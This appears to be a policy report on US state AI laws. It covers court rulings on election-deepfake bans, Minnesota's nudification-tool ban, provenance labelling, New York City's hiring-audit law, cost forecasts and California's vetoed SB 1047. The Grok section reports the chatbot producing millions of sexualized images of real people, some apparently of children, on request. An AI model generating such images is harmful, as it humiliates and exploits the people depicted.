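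Mendez first asked whether the law depended on content. It plainly did, because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It also favored some viewpoints, since a fake could be illegal if it made a candidate look bad but not if it made the same candidate look heroic. And it set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for ordinary speakers.

California replied that AB 2839 resembled the old rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. But the Supreme Court has refused to treat false speech in general as unprotected, even when the speaker knows it is false. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. Defamation law also lets only the people actually harmed sue, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient of a fake sue.

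Mendez did accept the state's reasons for acting, agreeing that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that deepfakes threaten it. The legislature had cited real cases, including robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden voice told people not to vote. Research in the record suggested that political deepfakes can confuse voters and weaken their trust in election results.

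California lost because it failed to show that it had to restrict this much speech. Mendez listed several alternatives, including defamation and privacy suits, a narrower statute, public education, fact-checking, and "counter speech", which means answering a falsehood with the truth. California's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for anyone to correct them. The plaintiffs' expert answered that crowdsourced fact-checking already works at scale, citing X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok. Under strict scrutiny, the state loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that the alternatives would fail.

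The court rejected the law despite its exemption for labeled satire. The required label was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and in Mendez's words it "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez thought the remaining rule would make even less sense, because it would require labels on satire but not on fakes intended to deceive.

The court also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please the candidate's base and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the campaign.

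This reasoning has a serious gap, because most of the legal remedies on Mendez's list work slowly. Winning a defamation suit a year after losing an election doesn't change the election result. Campaign Legal Center was among those defending AB 2839, in its brief in *Kohls v. Bonta*. But the law would still have been a poor solution, because it let almost anyone sue over almost any unlabeled fake that might hurt a candidate.

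The order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the plaintiffs (Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert), but the state could in principle still enforce it against others. They could cite an opinion that found the law invalid in every application, though another judge would not be bound to agree.

### Hawaii lost and Minnesota has not

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, banned the reckless distribution of election deepfakes from February of each election year until the general election. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and an offender who intended to cause violence could be guilty of a felony. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, the federal district court in Hawaii struck the law down on January 30, 2026, three days before the ban was due to apply again.

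Act 191 avoided one of California's mistakes by covering fakes that changed votes in either direction, but it was broader in other ways. It applied to anything made with "digital technology", which it didn't define, and the state's lawyers conceded that it could cover a private message to one person. Judge Shanlyn Park found that it failed strict scrutiny and was too vague. Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

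Hawaii's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. But under Supreme Court precedent, a state cannot restrict speech just to save money. The experts disagreed about whether counterspeech works. Park decided that it appeared to be a workable alternative "despite the competing evidence", which is debatable, because a judge at that stage is supposed to identify factual disputes and leave them for trial. The outcome would probably have been the same anyway, because Hawaii had offered no evidence that its existing laws on defamation and election fraud were inadequate, and nothing in the legislative record indicated whether lawmakers had considered alternatives.

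Minnesota's law still stands, and the state has not yet had to defend its constitutionality on appeal. The 2023 statute makes it a crime to share a realistic fake of someone without their consent, close to an election, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Under a 2024 amendment, a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls sued again, this time with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video.

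Kohls and Franson both lost in the Eighth Circuit on February 9, 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) explained that Kohls could not sue because a video labeled as parody is not a deepfake under Minnesota's definition, which requires that a reasonable person would believe it. Franson could sue, but had voted for the law as a legislator and then waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, a delay that was reason enough to refuse one. The court did not address whether the law is constitutional, and Franson may still win at trial.

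X sued separately over the Minnesota law in 2025. The judge paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let its Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December, she ruled that X had not shown the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). As of August 2026, the Kohls case was on hold while the court considered coordinating the two cases (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024).

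Minnesota will need better evidence if the court in either case considers the First Amendment. Jeff Hancock, one of the state's experts, submitted a declaration on why free speech can't counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited a journal article that did not exist, an error that came from Hancock's use of ChatGPT in drafting. The judge excluded the declaration.

The Harris video shows how much a definition matters. Minnesota's law didn't cover the video because Kohls had labeled it, regardless of the size of the lettering. In California, the same label protected the video only if it met the state's specifications. Minnesota's approach restricts satirists less and leaves fewer people with grounds to challenge the law, but it can't ensure that a label stays on the video. Franson's followers saw an unlabeled copy, and the record included evidence that a governor and a US senator had thought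 the video realistic.

### What a narrower election law could do

Mendez suggested several laws that might survive. A state could ban fakes that actually interfere with voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also let only candidates who have suffered real harm sue, as in defamation. The New Hampshire robocalls were among California's best examples of the danger. They told people to stay home, so a law against interfering with voters could probably cover them. That law would not cover a fake confession released just before an election, which is closer to what most legislators had in mind.

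Disclosure rules are less certain. Campaigns already have to say who paid for an ad, and courts judge these rules under a somewhat easier test than strict scrutiny. Mendez refused California's request to apply that test, partly because satirists are creative speakers and not campaigns. A rule requiring a short label on paid ads by candidates and political committees would therefore have a better chance in court than AB 2839 did. But Mendez also wrote that even pure transparency rules face strict scrutiny if they compel noncommercial speech, so a court in the western states might strike down that rule too.

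Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy reported in 2024 that AI disclaimers on political ads made viewers think worse of the candidate who ran the ad. If that holds in real campaigns, few candidates will label their ads unless a law makes them, much as sellers in the sales-call experiment had reason to hide their bots. Requiring labels could deter deceptive ads but also hurt a campaign that used AI only to draw a crowd scene.

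Penalizing the sponsor also does not necessarily protect voters. Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though people believed the labels. Those messages were written arguments, and a label might work better on a fake video of a candidate because the video contains a factual claim that the label could correct. An experiment to test this would have to measure both whether viewers still believed the fabricated event after seeing the label and what they thought of the candidate.

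### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first national elections with heavy use of AI advertising. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is less informative than it sounds because it implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the ads. The $187 million includes ads that used AI images in place of stock footage, so it measures how widely campaigns used AI, not how much deception voters saw. The deceptive ads included a fabricated monologue attributed to a Senate candidate in Texas.

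By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). This share does not measure violations, because many states require no label and courts had blocked the laws in California and Hawaii. Laws in force may cover only realistic fakes of a person, or apply only in the few months before the vote. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to check how many of the videos covered by each state's law carried the required label.

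The figures show that campaigns seldom volunteer the information, which is a reason to doubt voluntary disclosure, but they don't show whether mandatory labels work. Comparing similar ads in states with and without enforceable label laws would be a better test, at least for state races, since a national campaign may run the same ad everywhere.

### Intimate images and the Grok episode

Sexual deepfakes raise fewer constitutional problems, and the harm is easier to see. Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

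California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January. In an interview carried by The Standard, he said that his office was seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and that xAI still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualized content. He added that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. xAI said it had added measures to refuse requests for sexualized images of real people.

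The company also said that it blocks users from making such images in places where they are illegal. This is unusually direct evidence that law can change a product, although regulators around the world were investigating xAI at the time, so the change can't be attributed to any single state. Blocking by location also differs from the uniform nationwide practice that Brookings expects under SB 53. If xAI adjusts Grok state by state, people in states without a ban get less protection, but researchers could compare states by sending the same requests from both sides of a border.

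Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law aimed at the tools. Legislators approved it 197 to 1. It lets the state fine technology companies that enable users to create AI-generated nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4.

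In the September ruling, the judge found that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it faced no urgent harm, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". The ruling does not establish that the law is constitutional. Minnesota has now kept two deepfake laws in force partly because their opponents sued late.

As a guest told *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (MPR News, 2026), the law still has better prospects than the election bans because California was restricting political speech. A ban on fake nudes also restricts speech based on its content, so it may well face strict scrutiny. But xAI doesn't dispute the state's interest in curbing the images, and the alternatives that led to California's loss are much weaker here. A fake campaign video does its damage when people believe it, but a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if everyone knows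 it is fake, so neither a label nor a fact-check repairs the harm. It is also easier to tell whether an image shows a real person undressed than whether a video might lose a candidate votes. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's older law against sharing private sexual images, even under strict scrutiny.

A ban on tools is easier to challenge in court than a ban on sharing, because it may be too broad if it also stops adults from making images of themselves or of others who have agreed. Section 230 should help xAI less than it helped X. It protects companies from liability for what others create, and an AI developer whose own system generates the picture is hard to describe as just a host.

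Federal law already covers part of this problem. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress can impose that deadline because Section 230 is its own statute, whereas California's 72-hour deadline for election fakes conflicted with Section 230. But the federal removal duty wasn't yet in force when the Grok images spread, and it applies only after someone has published an image and a victim has found it. Minnesota's law is meant to stop the tool from making the image at all.

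### Marking AI content at the source

Provenance laws require disclosure of where content came from, so legislators don't have to decide which fakes are harmful. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), signed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio their systems create, identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users the option of a visible label, and give the public a free tool for checking whether the provider's system made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to detect the markers and show the information to users.

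Because SB 942 applies to every subject, a satirist can't argue that it singles out political speech, and a hidden marker doesn't interfere with the satire. Companies could still argue that the law forces them to speak. xAI is challenging a different California law, on disclosing training data, which the state defends as serving "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

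The practical limits are more serious. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use a small or foreign tool that adds no marker, or try to strip the marker out. A missing marker therefore doesn't prove that a file is authentic, but people may wrongly trust the file because a checking tool found no sign of AI. Markers are most useful for content made with popular tools by people who aren't trying to hide it, such as a parody that loses its label when someone reposts it. With a marker that survived copying, Franson's followers could have learned what Kohls's original label said, provided that X checked for the marker and displayed the result.

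## Automated decision laws and the dispute over compliance costs, 2021 to 2026

Supporters of automated decision laws worry that software used in hiring, lending or housing can discriminate without anyone noticing, while opponents mostly object to the cost of checking for it. The best evidence on compliance comes from a New York City hiring law, because researchers and state auditors looked for the documents it requires. There is much less evidence on cost, because Colorado replaced its broad law before it took effect, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and most of the dollar figures in the debate are forecasts.

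### New York City's hiring law

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and job seekers have no private right of action.

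The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under older discrimination law.

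### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The results were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

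The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, so the 5% posting rate is, if anything, too high.

The law's definition makes it impossible to establish whether this is widespread noncompliance. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use the same software, and only one may have to audit it. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

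An employer with no visible audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". It meant they couldn't count the employers that should have complied and didn't. Among the 267 employers with jobs in the city, the share of covered employers that posted an audit could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered them all, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that posted. When the researchers asked employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

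The audits that employers did publish were also suspiciously favorable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

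Local Law 144 requires employers to publish evidence that others can use against them and offers them no legal protection, so employers with bad results have good reason not to publish. The researchers calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 for a full year of violations, while a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more. A legislature that wants honest audits would have to offer legal protection, raise the fines for not publishing, or have employers send their results to a regulator.

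Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central repository. Some employers or auditors posted each year's audit at the same web address as the previous year's, erasing the earlier results.

They also found that missing demographic data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose, in the example above, that 20 more women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The women's true selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and their true impact ratio would be 0.67, but the published ratio would still be 0.8.

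### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations, a poor method because rejected applicants seldom learn that software scored them. In September 2024 the department said it had received no complaints about the law (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). The department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), conceded in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". It had also received no new resources to enforce the law.

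In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. State auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

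These 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The finding therefore does not cover the far larger number that posted no audit. But it shows that the department could have found many more problems by reading public documents closely, without any new legal power.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given how little anyone could see. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The department declined to research why it received so few complaints, to look for violations beyond those complaints, or to investigate fully the problems the auditors had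 found.

City enforcement may now change. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If many more audits appear while the law's text stays the same, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. If few appear, the definition is a more likely cause.

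### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was much broader. It covered "high-risk" AI systems used in employment, education and several other fields. New York City only makes employers measure bias, but Colorado's law would have created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required risk management programs and annual impact assessments.

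Polis had doubts about the law and spent the next two years urging legislators to revise it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Legislators first postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. Then xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department challenged a provision on diversity. On April 27 a federal court blocked enforcement with a temporary restraining order, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser also promised not to enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

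Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions |
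| Discrimination | A duty to prevent it | No such duty; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Internal work | Risk management programs and annual impact assessments | Documentation and record-keeping |
| Rights and duties towards the person affected | Secondary to the prevention duties | Notice and human review, now the center of the law |
| Status | Never took effect | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

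Though weaker in some respects, the replacement voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools, as the law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026), republished by Mondaq. A vendor with strong bargaining power therefore can't push the cost of its own discrimination onto a small employer. New York City's law puts every duty on employers, even though vendors usually control the data needed for a good audit.

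But "materially influence" could cause the same trouble as New York City's definition. A company may say that its staff only glanced at a score, and a rejected applicant will struggle to prove otherwise. The attorney general must adopt rules on the law's disclosure requirements by January 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law takes effect the same day, so companies may have little time to study the final rules.

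Colorado's original law produced no evidence about discrimination because it never applied to any decisions. Companies that built impact assessments early spent money on a requirement that was later dropped, while those that waited lost nothing.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia's legislature narrowly passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. Developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in important decisions, and companies using such AI would have needed a risk management plan or a recognized industry framework. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, calling it "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework", as Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) reports. Youngkin also argued that the bill's rigid rules would not keep up with the technology and would burden startups the most.

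Virginia's governor vetoed the state's algorithmic discrimination bill even though observers had considered it friendlier to business than Colorado's, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* (2025).

One argument against the bill was that it would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). That total means little without the number of companies paying it. Divided among 30 developers, it would be $1 million each, which could put a startup out of business, while among 3,000 it would be $10,000 each.

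### Forecasts of what compliance costs

The most detailed forecast is *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which California commissioned to estimate the cost of new rules under its privacy act covering automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Rinehart redid part of that work using language models in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Two often-repeated figures on the cost of differing state laws appear in Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) and in an article by Crenshaw for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby.

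| Forecast | Sponsor | Method | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's first estimate, 2024 | State of California | Hours × wages × businesses covered | $3.5 billion in the first year, including $835 million for automated decisions | Hours and coverage are largely guesses |
| California's revision, 2025 | State of California | Projected savings from a narrower draft | $2.25 billion less in the first year | Counts the savings from weaker rules, not the protection lost |
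| Rinehart, 2025 | American Enterprise Institute | Three chatbots acting as compliance officers | 80 to 730 hours per business for automated decisions, against an official 240 to 360 | No check against real companies |
| Fortune, 2026 | Unnamed industry sources | Not explained | 17% added to the cost of AI systems | Readers can't check it |
| Crenshaw | US Chamber of Commerce | Combined cost of several California rules | Nearly $16,000 a year per small business | Includes privacy and cybersecurity, and covers one state |

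Behnke and colleagues arrived at $835 million by multiplying a cost per business by a number of businesses. They assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to add the required notices and opt-outs, which at $91.14 an hour is $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy act used automated tools for significant decisions, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% and averaged the results. This amounts to assuming about 30,500 businesses at a midpoint cost of $27,342 each.

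The same method would give about $360 million if only a quarter of the businesses used such tools, and $1.4 billion if all of them did. The hours are also uncertain. Industry experts supplied an estimate for risk assessments, but the economists relied partly on their own judgment for automated decisions.

The full $3.5 billion overstates the cost of AI regulation. Cybersecurity audits account for $2.1 billion of it, according to a critique published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024). The critique, which businesses had an interest in promoting, argued that the official total was still far too low, partly because the state had counted too few businesses, and that the estimate left out how consumers and companies would react to the rules.

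The benefits are equally hard to assign. The California Department of Finance (2024) cited projected benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year and an average of $18.6 billion a year over ten years, far more than the projected costs. But the first-year benefits come mainly from less cybercrime, so they don't show whether notices and opt-outs for automated decisions are worth $835 million.

In May 2025 the privacy agency issued a narrower draft, which it expected to cost 64% less in the first year, as the National Law Review (2025) reports. That left a cost of about $1.25 billion. The agency cut the cost by dropping references to AI, covering fewer automated tools and easing the audit rules, not by finding a cheaper way to provide the same protection. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that the new definition left out many harmful uses and wanted it to include tools that only assist a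 decision. Critics told LAist that employers could escape the rules by calling a tool advisory. The saving was real for businesses that no longer had to comply, but it may have come from recreating the largest loophole in New York City's law.

Rinehart thought the official hours were too low, so he prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For automated decisions, Claude and Grok gave 450 to 730 hours in the first year, well above the official range, while ChatGPT gave 80 to 300, mostly below it. All three models' estimates of costs in later years were higher than the state's projections.

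This is a clever way to find tasks that an official estimate might have missed, but a poor way to establish what they cost. The models had no company's time sheets, and their answers differed by a factor of nine. Official estimates are not reliable either. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours, which makes it hard to assume that official figures are always too low.

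Rinehart's ten-year totals seem to contain a separate mistake. Using the state's own assumptions, Rinehart puts the cost of California's automated decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the state projected $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which adds up to $2 billion to $3.1 billion over ten years. Discounting future costs would make the sum smaller. The totals for risk assessments are also about ten times too high.

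### The cost of differing state laws

A company operating in several states may have to study several definitions and keep several sets of records. That cost is real and is a central argument for federal uniformity, but neither of the business side's figures measures it. Crenshaw's $16,000 is the cost of complying with California's rules, so a single national law with the same requirements might cost nearly as much. The article's example of a coffee shop owner thinking twice about AI is also strange, because the state counted only about 52,000 covered businesses, and one test for coverage is handling data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year.

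The Fortune article gives a better example: a hiring tool that has to satisfy California's testing and record-keeping rules, Colorado's impact assessment requirement and New York City's audit requirement. Some of the same test data might serve for all three, which could reduce the total compliance cost. Colorado's requirement was still law when the article appeared in January 2026, but it never took effect.

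A sound estimate of the cost of variation among state laws would take the cost of complying with all of them and subtract the cost of complying with one equally strict national law. Comparing fifty state laws with no law at all would overstate the cost of variation, because it would include costs that a single national law would also impose.

### Who bears a fixed cost

Small companies have a stronger complaint about costs that don't depend on company size. If every company pays the same amount F, the burden on a company with annual revenue R is F/R, so a company with 250 times the revenue bears 1/250 of the burden.

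The top of California's range for compliance costs is $32,810 in the first year. Behnke and colleagues expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much, or at most $9,843. The first-year figure equals about 1.6% of revenue for a small recruitment firm that uses a screening tool and has revenue of $2 million. It equals about 0.007% for an AI developer with revenue of $500 million, about the level at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin.

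| | Recruitment firm, $2 million | AI developer, $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| First year, $32,810 | 1.6% of revenue | 0.007% of revenue |
| Later years, up to $9,843 | 0.5% of revenue | 0.002% of revenue |

A firm with a 5% profit margin would lose about a third of its first-year profit to a cost of 1.6% of revenue. Real costs aren't completely fixed, since a large developer has more products and more paperwork. But even if the developer spent 100 times as much as the recruitment firm, its cost as a share of revenue would be less than half the recruitment firm's.

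States can reduce this imbalance by exempting small companies or by letting them share the work. New York City, for instance, allows employers that use the same vendor's tool to pool their data for an audit if each contributes its own. AI may also do more of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that some rules should take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. This would help small firms most, but someone would have to decide when AI had become capable enough, and people would go without the rule's protection until then.

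The example is a poor guide to frontier laws. In its comments on California's frontier AI report, the same institute, LawAI, distinguished discrimination rules, which can apply to many startups, from rules for a few large developers with steady investment. The argument that compliance will ruin small businesses is much weaker against a law that exempts them from its heaviest duties.

### What employers actually did

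None of these forecasts measures what companies have paid. New York City's law has been in force since 2023, so researchers could ask employers what their audits cost and how many staff hours they took. California could do the same for its own rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) describes as imposing extensive new obligations from January 2026. Even a survey of a few dozen companies would be a better check on the official hours than more chatbot estimates.

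Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that some clients had stopped using AI hiring tools because of the New York City law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that estimates based on staff hours miss some losses. An employer that abandons a useful tool spends nothing on compliance but may lose time or good candidates.

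It is also unclear whether applicants lose or gain when employers abandon these tools. Some of Schulman's clients had hoped that AI would find people outside their usual networks, and many finance firms have traditionally hired through alumni groups and word of mouth. The law made hiring less fair at those firms if the abandoned tools were less biased than the recruiters who replaced them, but it helped applicants, even without an audit, if the tools were more biased. To find out, a researcher would need each employer's selection rates from before and after it dropped the tool, which Local Law 144 does not require employers to report when they stop using one.

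## California's vetoed safety bill SB 1047, 2024 to mid-2025

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent disasters that had not yet happened, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software, by contrast, respond to harms that people have already suffered. Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times and passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

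### What the bill would have required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered large modified versions of those models. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation.

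These two tests interact. If one operation costs c dollars, the bill covered a training run of N operations only if

N > 10^26 and N > 10^8/c.

Once computing costs less than a dollar per 10^18 operations, the second condition is the stricter one. If the price then halves, the smallest covered model doubles in size, so falling prices would have exempted larger and larger models from the law.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill required the protocol to describe the developer's tests for "critical harm" and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

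The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, so a company that had released a model openly did not need to be able to switch off other people's copies.

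SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it internally for anything except training and evaluation. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, including contractors, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations.

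Liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm occurred.

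The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. That describes the protocol fairly, but it understates the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have let a court overrule a company's own judgment.

### Supporters and opponents

Wiener argued that voluntary safety commitments "are not enforceable" and that Congress was too paralyzed to replace them, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also supported it.

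People who agreed that AI was dangerous still disagreed about SB 1047. Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all signed an earlier public warning that AI could threaten human existence, but OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it cautious approval.

In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It had asked for changes in July, and an Assembly committee made many of them on August 15. Legislators dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and limited penalties for violations that had caused no harm, among other changes. Anthropic saw the main benefit in requiring companies to adopt a safety protocol and be truthful about it, since nothing stopped them from misleading the public about their tests. It still disliked the customer checks required of cloud companies,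 the short deadline for incident reports, and the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic already had such a protocol, so complying with the central duty would have cost it less than it would have cost rivals without one.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models because they had the expertise on weapons and national security. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was largely true, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models but objected to a state running them rather than to what they required.

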